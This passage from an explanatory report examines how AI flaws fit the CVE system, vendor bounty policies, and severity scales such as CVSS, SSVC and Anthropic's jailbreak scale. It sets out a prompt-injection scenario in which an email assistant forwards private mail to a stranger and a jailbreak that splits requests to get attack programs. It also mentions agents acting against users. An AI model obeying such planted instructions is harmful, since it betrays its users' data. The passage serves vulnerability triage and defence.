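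NVIDIA's argument also relies on a narrower description of the CVE system than the current rules support. The company mentions confidentiality, integrity and availability, but leaves out violations of security policy. It describes CVE records as being for discrete, fixable weaknesses, although a CNA should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. Its strongest point is that recording that a particular model is open to jailbreaks gives a security team nothing to install or switch off.

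NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model deliberately sabotaged during training. An attacker might add examples that teach an image classifier to mislabel any picture containing a certain symbol. The sabotaged weights are a specific file that users can identify and delete. Rule 4.1.8 lets a CNA treat products modified to become malicious as vulnerabilities, so NVIDIA's position is close to the CVE rules here.

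The CVE programme has been developing its own guidance on which AI flaws should qualify. Its AI Working Group formed in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. That December, the group was preparing a survey on the question, and a CVE Board member warned that outside organisations might decide it if the programme did not. A draft of the guidance was circulating by May 2025, according to the programme's minutes (CVE Program, 2025). In October, the CVE Board discussed a draft playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. The working group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's view but leaves more room for exceptions. The board was still considering whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

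Others, such as the security company Zafran, argue that the lack of something like a CVE identifier for AI-specific problems slows their repair after discovery. Zafran points to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which classifies AI failures by the stage of development at which they arise. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes a plan to adapt the CVE process for machine-learning flaws that fall outside the usual definition of a vulnerability. It acknowledges that the process is mostly untested. A separate list would suit bias and invented facts, which can be serious without being security flaws, but there is little evidence for Zafran's claim that identifiers would speed up repairs.

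### What "independently fixable" means for a trained model

Two flaws count separately if engineers can fix one without fixing the other. In conventional software, engineers can often identify the line of code that needs to change. Most of a trained model's behaviour can't be traced to a line of code, and further training to correct one response may alter many others.

The number of flaws in an AI system can depend on which repair the company chooses, and perhaps on how well it works. Suppose a researcher finds fifty prompts that make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb. Blocking each prompt with its own filter would suggest fifty flaws, while retraining the model to recognise such requests better would suggest one if it stopped all fifty prompts. But the retraining might stop only forty-three, and nobody would know beforehand which seven would still work.

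The fifty prompts would probably share one record under the CVE rules' default for such uncertainty, if they qualified for a record at all. A shared record would keep the list short, but it would be vague, and it would be hard to say when the company had fixed the flaw. After OpenAI's mitigation, BleepingComputer could still make the Time Bandit jailbreak work with small changes. When a fix is incomplete, rule 4.2.8 lets a CNA treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier.

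Thousands of developers may adapt the same published model weights for their own products. If the weights count as shared code, a flaw in them gets one CVE identifier however many products inherit it. But each developer's retraining may have removed or changed the flaw. If a CNA cannot tell whether the products still share the flawed part, it should assign separate identifiers, which could create a great many records for what began as one flaw.

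"Independently fixable" therefore has a clear meaning for the software around a model and for a distinct component such as a filter. For behaviour learned in training, someone must first decide what kind of repair counts. This makes it hard to count flaws, but it does not show that they are unreal. Piao and colleagues report that OpenAI has argued that model security issues are unsuited to bounty programmes because they are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. That may be a good reason not to pay for reports, but a flaw being hard to fix is not a ground for refusing it a CVE record.

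### OpenAI's policy and the CVE rules

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. Its CVE assignment policy, published on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025), covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, and directs people to separate safety channels for those.

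The CVE rules would probably exclude most jailbreaks too. This exclusion goes further because it covers all jailbreaks, whatever their cause, including the unusual one that exposes a specific fault in a safeguard. The policy does not list prompt injection as an exclusion. An injection that let a stranger read someone's files would seem to be in scope, because it would breach confidentiality.

OpenAI also limits identifiers to flaws that are exploitable and "important security issues". The CVE rules set no minimum severity for publicly known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* recommends a record for qualifying public disclosures "regardless of severity level". The pilot is for AI companies that find flaws in other people's products, so it does not govern how OpenAI handles flaws in its own, but it is a good guide to the programme's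 approach. It tells participants not to assign identifiers where the only dangerous set-up is unsupported or has no real-world relevance. OpenAI's policy conflicts little with the programme's approach if "important" is meant to exclude only such cases, but it departs from the programme's recommendation if minor flaws get no record.

OpenAI will also generally not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, which run ChatGPT. This is defensible when OpenAI fixes a minor flaw before anyone else knows of it, but not once somebody has published the flaw. Rule 4.2.3 also applies to cloud technology, but because OpenAI's policy includes the word "generally", the company may still comply with the rule if it considers the facts of each case.

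In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE records for cloud flaws that required no action from customers, and Google later did the same, according to the CVE Board. Board members worried that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) might misunderstand what this practice required of them.

Two smaller exclusions in OpenAI's policy could matter for software that people install. OpenAI will not assign identifiers for misconfigurations. That is reasonable when a customer has made an unwise change, but the CVE rules recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. The policy also covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. The CVE rules make no distinction based on who found a flaw, and GitLab's October 2026 record credits one of its own staff. If OpenAI's engineers find a flaw in installed software and customers need to upgrade, the rules recommend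 disclosing it and assigning an identifier.

Most of these differences concern recommendations, which OpenAI can depart from without breaking a binding rule. However, OpenAI's decision is not final. A researcher who had published a server-side flaw in ChatGPT could cite OpenAI's policy as an advance refusal and ask a Root to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

### Where other companies send reports

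A company can refuse to give a flaw a CVE record and still want people to report it. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks, and it may pay for security reports submitted through its bounty programme.

Anthropic has done more to include jailbreaks in its bounties. By August 2025 it was inviting reports of any safety concern about its Claude models and had widened its bounty to cover attacks on their safeguards, according to Piao and colleagues. The bounty it opened in mid-2026 pays for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic also became a CNA on 28 July 2026, for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Anthropic does not have to give a CVE identifier to a jailbreak it pays for.

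In 2025, Google had a separate reward programme for abuse risks, saying they are often inherent in a product's features. It did not accept jailbreaks as security reports, partly because it thought complete prevention might be impossible. It accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker works out a model's weights or design, because these are often sensitive intellectual property.

Microsoft also accepted reports of model extraction and of inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected result. It had a separate severity table for AI flaws and changed its AI rules more often than any other company that Piao and colleagues examined, mainly to adjust how it assessed rewards. The details for Google and Microsoft date from August 2025, and both companies may well have changed their rules since.

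One company could therefore pay for a finding that another would only refer elsewhere. Suppose a researcher discovers a prompt that makes any chatbot write working malware. In mid-2026, Anthropic would have offered a bounty for it. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, it belonged in a safety channel, and Google would have rejected it under its security programme. If the prompt also let the researcher read other customers' conversations, all three companies would have had a conventional security flaw to consider.

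### What vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues studied a much larger group of companies, 264 AI vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and other public sources for rules on reporting flaws. They found policies for 168 vendors, and only 48 of those policies mentioned AI flaws. The other 96 vendors, 36% of the total, had no public channel for reporting flaws.

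The researchers split the relevant text from those 48 vendors into 422 passages and coded them by subject. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 and agreed closely. They then counted how often a policy put each type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
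| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These figures describe what the policies covered. They are not acceptance rates for reports, because the study did not track what happened to individual reports. The number of companies is also small, so if one more had moved jailbreaking into scope, the share covering it would have risen from 27% to 36%.

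A policy's wording also affects the result. Vendors nearly always accepted flaws they described by effect, such as unauthorised access, but were less consistent about flaws they described by technique. The same prompt injection might fit either description. Some companies excluded a technique in general but made exceptions for demonstrated harm, so a low share does not mean that a vendor would ignore a jailbreak that led to stolen data.

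Companies whose policies do not mention AI may still accept reports about it. The policy for Cursor, an AI programming tool, did not mention AI flaws, yet its developers had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Only seven vendors explicitly refused all AI reports.

When companies excluded a flaw, the most common reason was that the researcher had not shown enough impact, and the second was that the model was behaving as expected. Others said they could not reproduce the problem. These concerns are sensible for a team with limited time, particularly because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. They also require the researcher to show harm, which is much easier for a stolen file than for a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous medical advice.

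Vendors generally paid at least as much for the AI flaws they accepted as for other flaws. Of 33 bounty programmes with public information on AI rewards, 20 used the same prices for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most comparable conventional ones, and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 events in the AI Incident Database involving the vendors they studied. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the events and misinformation for another 15%, while the policies concentrated on technical security. Part of that gap may exist because the database relies on news coverage, and a company can fix a security flaw without any journalist hearing of it. But companies' vulnerability programmes would often not have accepted a report from a person harmed by a chatbot's false statement.

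## How is severity scored, and what does a threshold decide?

The CVE rules recommend an identifier for any publicly known vulnerability, however minor, so severity rarely decides whether a record exists. It affects what people do next, such as which flaw a software company repairs first or whether a hospital switches off equipment to install an update. Each organization can set a severity threshold, the level of actual or possible harm at which a finding triggers a stated action.

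Some programmes use severity to decide which reports they accept. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI flaw bounty programme 0DIN, describes a score from 0 to 10 and a threshold for eligibility. A low score can therefore lead one organisation to postpone a repair and another to reject the report.

### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Most security teams describe severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A scorer answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw and gets a number from 0 to 10. JVN's *CVSS Calculator* explains that this number can be translated into a word to help organisations set priorities. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.

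CVSS version 4.0, the current one, has eleven basic inputs. Five describe how hard the attack is: whether the attacker can attack over the internet, must get round defences, must wait for the target to be in an unusual state, needs an account, or needs a victim to do something. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any other systems the attacker can reach through it. Experts ranked groups of input combinations by severity, and a calculator uses their rankings to look up the score. The arithmetic is easier to follow in version 3.1, which many records still use.

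Suppose a company's AI assistant reads employees' email. A stranger sends a message containing hidden instructions. When an employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwards private messages to the stranger. The first half of the score measures how easy this is, using a formula that the *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator* reproduces:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

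The stranger can attack over the internet (0.85), under ordinary conditions (0.77) and without an account (0.85), but an employee has to ask for the summary (0.62). Multiplying these four values by the CVSS constant of 8.22 gives 2.84.

The second half measures the damage:

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

A serious loss counts as 0.56 and no loss as 0. Only confidentiality is affected here, so the combined loss is 0.56, which the scorer multiplies by 6.42 to get 3.60. The two subscores add up to about 6.43. CVSS always rounds scores up to one decimal place, so the flaw scores 6.5, which is rated medium.

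Small changes to the assistant alter the rating:

| What the hidden instructions can do | An employee must ask for a summary | The assistant reads new mail automatically |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leak private messages | 6.5 (medium) | 7.5 (high) |
| Run any program on the company's computers | 8.8 (high) | 9.8 (critical) |

These figures assume that the damage stays within the flawed system. If the scorer treats the mailbox as a separate system from the assistant, version 3.1 uses a different formula and the first score rises from 6.5 to 7.4. That moves the flaw from medium to high without any change in what the attacker can do. An AI assistant may be connected to a dozen other services, so competent scorers could easily disagree about where the assistant ends. Version 4.0 removed this choice by having scorers rate losses in other systems separately, but they must still decide which systems those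 are.

CVSS also has no direct measure of how often an attack works. A prompt injection that succeeds once in fifty attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that always succeeds. One scorer could account for this by rating the attack as more complex, but another might not, because the attacker can send fifty emails.

Ordinary jailbreaks are a worse fit. They usually cause none of the three losses, in which case version 3.1 scores them 0 however easy they are to repeat. A scorer might argue that a jailbreak damages the integrity of the chatbot's safeguards, but the score would still not reflect what the user learned.

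Even for conventional flaws, the base score leaves out where the product is used. The CVSS SIG, which maintains the system, says in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that base scores describe "system-agnostic, worst-case severity". It strongly recommends adding information about current threats and the user's own environment. A company that lets the email assistant read only internal messages could lower its own score this way. However, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a security newsletter article, says that most organisations never added this information to their CVSS scores and predicts that they won't add it to jailbreak scores either.

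### Evidence that attackers will use a flaw

A severe flaw may never be exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it uses over 1,400 features, including data from companies that observe attacks. A vulnerability with a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.1% would do great damage if exploited, but it probably won't be in the next 30 days. A team that can fix only one flaw this week might reasonably choose one with a CVSS score of 7.5 and a 60% chance of exploitation instead.

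The newsletter reports that version 3 of EPSS performed 82% better than earlier versions, and that companies can use it to cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. It also cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. These figures are a few years old, but they concern a real weakness in CVSS, which was designed to measure harm, not likelihood. EPSS is limited too, because it gives everyone the same probability for a flaw, whether the affected computer runs a hospital's intensive care unit or a screen in the lobby.

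CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA has long required three things before it adds a flaw: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as an update. It does not require a minimum severity score, so a medium-rated flaw can enter the catalogue while thousands of critical ones stay out.

Neither system helps much with jailbreaks, because both depend on CVE identifiers, which most jailbreaks do not get. Evidence of use is also harder to obtain, because often only the company that runs a hosted chatbot has its logs, whereas many security companies can see the traffic when attackers exploit a flaw in a widely used web server.

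### Decision trees in place of scores

Another approach is to do without a single score and ask what a particular organisation should do. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* sets out the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method in which users answer a short series of questions and follow a decision tree to a priority. As CERT/CC describes it, a supplier or a company that uses the product ends with one of four results:

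- **Defer:** do nothing at present.
- **Scheduled:** do the work in the normal course of maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** act sooner than usual, with extra resources if necessary.
- **Immediate:** use every available resource, and stop normal operations if need be.

Suppliers and customers ask different questions because they have different decisions to make. The supplier of the email assistant would consider whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how useful it is to an attacker, how much control it gives, and whether it endangers the public. A customer would also start with exploitation, then consider how exposed its own copy is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and what harm would follow for people and for its own work. The flaw would have the same CVSS base score for every customer, but a law firm whose assistant reads mail from anyone might have to act at once, while a factory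 that uses it only for internal messages might wait for the next scheduled update.

CERT/CC has defined the possible answers, and two of the definitions matter for AI. An attack with a very low random chance of gaining total control is classed as giving only "partial" control. This fits a prompt injection that seldom succeeds, and nothing in CVSS fits one as well. The definition of harm extends beyond data loss to injury, financial loss, environmental damage and psychological harm, so a companion chatbot that an attacker manipulated into distressing its users could register on this scale.

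However, the thresholds for such harms are high. Emotional harm that sends several people to therapy is "negligible", and so are financial losses that several people cannot readily absorb. The earlier chatbot thefts from forty bank customers would also be "negligible" unless they were likely to bankrupt several of the customers. A single death is "critical". The scale has to cover harms as large as the collapse of a financial system, which is why its labels can seem harsh. A bank could still treat the thefts as urgent because of their effect on its own business.

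Organisations that pass reports between researchers and suppliers have a separate decision tree. CERT/CC normally declines a report if the flaw is already public or nobody has contacted the supplier. It makes an exception if the flaw affects several suppliers, is extremely useful to attackers and endangers public safety. Kuszmar had tried to reach OpenAI about Time Bandit and had not published it, so neither ground for refusal applied. CERT/CC is also less likely to take a case when the supplier is already working on it, so OpenAI's failure to respond was another reason to help. Whether CERT/CC takes a case can therefore depend on who else is dealing with the flaw as well as on how dangerous it is.

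CISA adapted SSVC for its own use and published an *SSVC Calculator* that takes users through a decision tree. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order to US federal agencies, later replaced repair requirements driven by CVSS with SSVC. CISA had also set deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalogue since 2021, so the newsletter slightly overstates the role of CVSS when it says that base scores had for years been the primary input for the government's deadlines. The directive makes an agency's deadline depend more on exploitation and exposure, and less on how bad a flaw would be in the worst case.

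SSVC needs more information than CVSS, and according to the newsletter, much of it is missing. An agency cannot judge its exposure to a flaw if the record does not clearly identify the affected products. Since April 2026, NIST has filled such gaps promptly only for the records it prioritizes. Suppliers can add the details themselves, but smaller ones may not have the staff.

### More reports than anyone can assess

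AI has made this shortage worse by making flaws easier to find. On 30 July 2026 the CVE programme held an online forum on the subject, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the forum notes (CVE Program, 2026), some participants described getting at least ten times as many reports as before, and others received batches of hundreds of issues. Respondents said that checking reports had become the main bottleneck, and many mentioned burnout.

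These are impressions from people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated their survey as a trial. Ben Edwards of the security firm Empirical Security looked at how many records individual CNAs were publishing. He found signs of recent growth but warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. People have to confirm a finding before it becomes a record, so a CNA could receive ten times as many reports and publish only a few more records if most of the reports were wrong or its staff could not keep up.

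Many of the reports are poor. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities. Bad reports used to be easy to spot, but they now often look professional, so staff spend longer finding out that they are wrong. Some refer to files or functions that do not exist in the product.

AI tools also exaggerate severity. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that this happens particularly when someone asks a model for a score without having it work through the criteria. Models may do better if they assess each CVSS input separately against its definition. For the email assistant, the model would assess whether the attacker needs an account and whether an employee has to do anything, and the score would be calculated from the answers. A person can check each answer, which is much harder when the model gives only a score such as 9.8.

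Several speakers thought the number of records was the wrong thing to worry about. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use. If so, a longer list does not mean proportionally greater danger, but it makes the few dangerous entries harder to find.

Chris Nims of Capital One, a US bank, questioned the need for so much sorting, because his engineers could spend longer debating whether a flaw was exploitable than fixing it. The bank uses AI to write fixes, and about 80% of those he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. His argument is strong for a company that controls its own code and updates it often. It does not help a hospital that must wait for a supplier's update and then test it on medical equipment, or a volunteer who maintains a free software library in the evenings.

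Rating flaws one at a time can also understate their danger. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys noted that attackers combine flaws. One might reveal an employee's username and another let anyone who knows a username reset its password. Each could be rated medium, and a company that repaired only "high" and "critical" flaws would leave both in place.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

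Severity matters even more for jailbreaks because a company learns so little from the fact that one exists. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. If every model has jailbreaks, a rule that treated each one as an emergency would keep companies in emergency response all the time.

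Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is an attempt to rank jailbreaks on five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Anthropic developed the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, a joint security programme.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic describes the ends of each:

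| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same help from existing tools | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | One prompt works on the first or second try |
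| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or almost anyone could find it |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at getting a language model to cooperate. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot is easy to weaponise, even if it produces nothing an experienced hacker would want. Another jailbreak might take an expert in language models a week to set up but yield attacks that no existing tool could produce.

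Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model writes ten attack programs and only two work, an attacker who cannot tell which two has gained little. Identifying the working programs takes much of the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

The CJS scale covers only hacking, so a serious jailbreak can have no rating. For example, the scale doesn't cover instructions for making drugs, which the Time Bandit jailbreak could produce. Scams that involve no malware also fall outside the safeguards that the scale accompanies. Anthropic publishes Claude's standing instructions and does not treat getting Claude to reveal them as a security risk.

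### From four scores to one level

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines an initial level. The one exception is a jailbreak with no capability gain, which goes straight to CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

Suppose a researcher finds that a model will write working attack programs if she breaks her request into a dozen harmless-looking pieces. No widely available tool can write such programs, but some of the model's fail and it takes an expert to see why, so she gives the method 3 out of 4 for capability gain. She gives it 1 for breadth because it works on two similar kinds of flaw, and another 1 because it needs careful prompting and several attempts. She found it after months of work and has told only the company, so she gives it 0 for discoverability, which brings the total to 5.

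Now suppose a stranger finds the method and posts it online with a program that automates the prompting. The discoverability score rises to its maximum and the ease score also rises, although the model has not changed and the attack programs are no better than before. If somebody then improved the technique until it produced reliable, expert-level help with almost any attack, it would score near the top on every axis. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is much like this, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks.

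Ratings therefore need regular revision. If a company rated the researcher's private report and never revisited it, the rating would be wrong as soon as the method became public. Ratings can also fall over time, because the assessor measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of rating.

Addition can also hide an extreme value. Compare two jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
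|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert-level attack on one vulnerability | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Moderate help with a few tasks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The two jailbreaks have the same total score, so they get the same initial severity level wherever the boundaries between levels lie. But if the single vulnerability is in software that runs power stations, most people would want the company to deal with the first jailbreak sooner.

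CVSS is less prone to this problem on the damage side. Under the version 3.1 formula, one serious loss gives a combined loss of 0.56 out of a possible 0.915, so zeros for the other two losses can't dilute it much. Adding the scores is easier to defend if each point on an axis is meant to multiply the danger by the same amount, as on a logarithmic scale, and Anthropic does describe its levels as exponential. But equal weights for all four axes would still be a guess until someone compares the ratings with the harm that jailbreaks cause.

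To handle such cases, Anthropic lets assessors raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but not lower it. The company gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. There may be no way to stop the jailbreak soon, because it exploits a basic ability of the model. Or it may combine with other unresolved findings into something materially worse, as in Abbasi's point about combined flaws.

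An assessor could raise the rating of the power-station jailbreak for the first of these reasons. But this depends on the assessor's judgement, because the sum would not flag the case. Setting a minimum rating for any finding that scores 4 for capability gain would be more predictable, but it would also give some very narrow findings a high rating. The present draft leaves those cases to the assessor's discretion.

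The floor can also produce ratings that are too high. Suppose a company offers a model to only twenty vetted security firms and watches every conversation. A jailbreak of that model is probably less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a public one, but the assessor cannot lower the level for that reason. The rule errs on the side of caution, and it stops a company from calculating an embarrassing level and then finding reasons to lower it.

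The Resilient Cyber newsletter's main criticism of the scale is that it does not account for how a model is deployed. In its example, the same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a disaster in a model that can operate a company's live systems by itself. The criticism is right about AI agents, but it matters less for the jailbreaks that CJS was mainly designed for. An attacker who gets a chatbot to write malware uses it elsewhere, so it makes little difference what the chatbot was connected to. When a jailbreak causes a model to take harmful actions itself, the assessor needs to know which systems the model can access, and none of the four axes measures that.

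### Other scales for AI flaws

0DIN's jailbreak score gives more weight to how many companies' models a technique affects. The formula is:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × flexibility + 0.3 × danger)

The first two terms are the shares of tested vendors and tested models that the jailbreak works on. The others cover how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that works on every tested vendor and model and on any subject, but produces nearly harmless output (0.1 for danger), scores 7.3. One that works on a fifth of the vendors and models and on half the subjects, but produces the most dangerous output possible, scores 5.3.

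That order makes sense for a bounty programme looking for industry-wide weaknesses, since a technique that works on every model may reveal something about how companies train them. A government worried about attacks should reverse it. Under CJS, the harmless technique might well be rated CJS-0, because an attacker would gain nothing from it.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026, according to Resilient Cyber. AIVSS covers a much wider range of problems than CJS, including poisoned training data and agents that act against their users' wishes, though its first version concentrates on agents. Like CVSS, it produces a number, and its developers have also connected it to SSVC's decision trees, which could let a company take deployment into account. But poisoned data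 and misbehaving agents are very different problems, and it may be hard to say what a 7 for one has in common with a 7 for the other.

In 2025, Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws was closer to conventional security scoring. The severity of a prompt injection depended mainly on whether an attacker could take another user's data or act on that user's behalf, and whether the victim had to do anything first. The email assistant would be easy to place in such a table, but a jailbreak that only gave its own user forbidden text would not be, since it harms no other user.

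The email flaw would thus have a clear rating under Microsoft's scale and CVSS, but none under CJS. A jailbreak that got a model to write excellent malware could be critical under CJS and score 0 under CVSS. The scales use similar numbers and labels, but a "high" on one can be compared with a "high" on another only after checking what each measures.

### Who assigns the rating

Resilient Cyber also objects that AI companies maintaining the scale would be grading their own models, and they have an obvious interest in low ratings. The newsletter would prefer that an independent body take over the scale, and considers AIVSS the most natural choice. The newsletter's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of AIVSS. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' control but not end their influence.

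Companies already commonly grade their own flaws in conventional security, as Amazon did with Strands Agents Tools. But anyone can check that rating by installing the old version of the package, trying the attack and working through the CVSS inputs. A jailbreak rating is harder to check because the company may be keeping the technique secret for good reasons, and outsiders can't test how broad or easy it is without it. The floor rule doesn't solve this, because the company chooses the four scores that determine the floor.

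Outside testers can fill some of the gap. After the dispute over Fable 5, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified Anthropic's claim about how well its new filter blocked the reported technique. With the same kind of access, testers could check a CJS rating, though they would also have to compare the model with other available tools.

Quartz (2026) described CJS as an industry-wide rubric in the making. Anthropic called it an early draft in July 2026 and asked for criticism. By early October, the company did not appear to have published a revision, and no other AI company appeared to have formally adopted the scale. Anthropic wants it to help developers sort new findings and describe risks to governments in consistent terms. A government could go further and, for example, require companies to report a jailbreak rated CJS-3 within a day. The rating would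 then have real consequences for the company that assigns it, which would make the case for having somebody else check it much stronger.

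## Does a flaw count if an attacker already has an easier or more harmful route?

Companies often respond to a reported flaw by pointing out that an attacker could do the same damage, or worse, in another way. The argument can be sound, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not act. People use it to claim that the flaw does not exist, that it is minor, or that nobody needs to hear about it.

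### The test as a subtraction

The argument compares the worst an attacker can do with the flaw against the worst the same attacker can do without it. Let H be the harm an attacker can cause by a given route. Then:

Added harm = (largest H among all routes, including the flaw) − (largest H among the other routes)

The answer is never negative. It is zero whenever some other route is at least as harmful as the flaw.

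One example is the hypothetical bank chatbot that a stranger can talk into changing the address on someone else's account. The figures are invented.

| Route | Most a thief could steal in a year |
|---|---:|
| Persuade a helpline clerk to reset an account | £100,000 |
| Talk the chatbot into changing an address | £40,000 |
| Steal bank statements from the post | £5,000 |

The worst outcome is £100,000 with or without the chatbot flaw, so the flaw adds nothing. If the bank then stops the helpline fraud by making its clerks call customers back before resetting anything, the worst outcome becomes £40,000 with the flaw and £5,000 without it. The flaw now adds £35,000, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. If the bank's staff threw away the original report because the flaw added no harm, they have no record of what is now a serious problem.

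The subtraction also treats two kinds of "other route" alike. An attacker may already have the right to do the harmful thing, or may be able to use another weakness or tool to get the same result. Security engineers have long had a good answer for the first case, but it does not carry over easily to the second.

### The airtight hatchway

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than 30 years, has written many blog posts about security reports that rely on circular reasoning. *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Chen, 2007) describes a typical one. The reporter installs a rogue service on a computer, logs on as an ordinary user, performs some operation, and becomes an administrator. But only an administrator can install a service, and an administrator can already make any user an administrator with a single command. The attack therefore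 requires the same rights it provides.

In another report, a file with a particular name in a particular directory made the machine fail until somebody restarted it. Only administrators could write to that directory, and as Chen (2013) pointed out, an administrator who wants to stop a computer can just shut it down.

Attackers who already have administrator rights cross no security boundary by using such a flaw, because it gives them no access they didn't already have. Later repairs won't change this, because none will take away an administrator's right to shut down the machine.

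Chen still thanked the person who found the file problem and said that Microsoft would fix it. Chen (2010) took the same view of a fault in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that only administrators could trigger. He considered it a bug that needed fixing, but not a security bug.

People who report flaws sometimes object that administrator rights are easy to get, because most malware obtains them early in an attack. Chen replied in *Reporting on what you could do* (2020) that this makes no difference, because an attacker with those rights has already succeeded and can switch off any defences a program might add. If the rights are too easy to get, the flaw is in whatever lets attackers get them.

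In July 2026 Chen dealt with another report of this kind, that an administrator could turn off security features. He compared it to calling a lock insecure because it opens from the inside, then realised that he had already written a post about the same mistake.

*Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* turns this reasoning into policy. Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance if a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it normally considers the flaw for a later version of Windows. Since January 2019, the criteria have stated that the line between an administrator and the ordinary Windows kernel is not a security boundary.

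Some security researchers think Microsoft's line excludes too many flaws. Gabriel Landau, writing for the software company Elastic, noted that Microsoft doesn't count the division between administrators and the kernel as a security boundary, yet defends it, for example with a blocklist of vulnerable drivers. Researchers at the security firm SafeBreach made a more practical objection, which SC Media reported in *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*. An attacker with administrator rights could replace parts of the kernel with older, vulnerable versions, then install malware there that neutralises security controls.

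The critics have a point, because Microsoft would have little reason to build those defences if an administrator could already do everything that an attacker in the kernel could do. Chen's argument depends on its assumption about what the attacker can already do, and that assumption is doubtful for the kernel.

Microsoft has made exceptions. In May 2026 it added a protection for encryption keys to its criteria, which aims to prevent even an attacker with administrator rights from exporting a protected key in readable form. A flaw that let an administrator export one would now qualify. The supplier decides where the boundaries are, so an attack that once fell outside the criteria may later qualify.

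The supplier may also have missed a route. In a 2019 post, Chen described a flaw that seemed to require administrator rights. Microsoft's engineers studied the code and found no way to exploit it without those rights, but they could not rule one out, so they fixed it anyway. The reporter then sent another administrator-only finding and suggested that Microsoft might turn that one into a real vulnerability too. Chen reasonably objected that his colleagues would have to spend a week proving that no such route existed.

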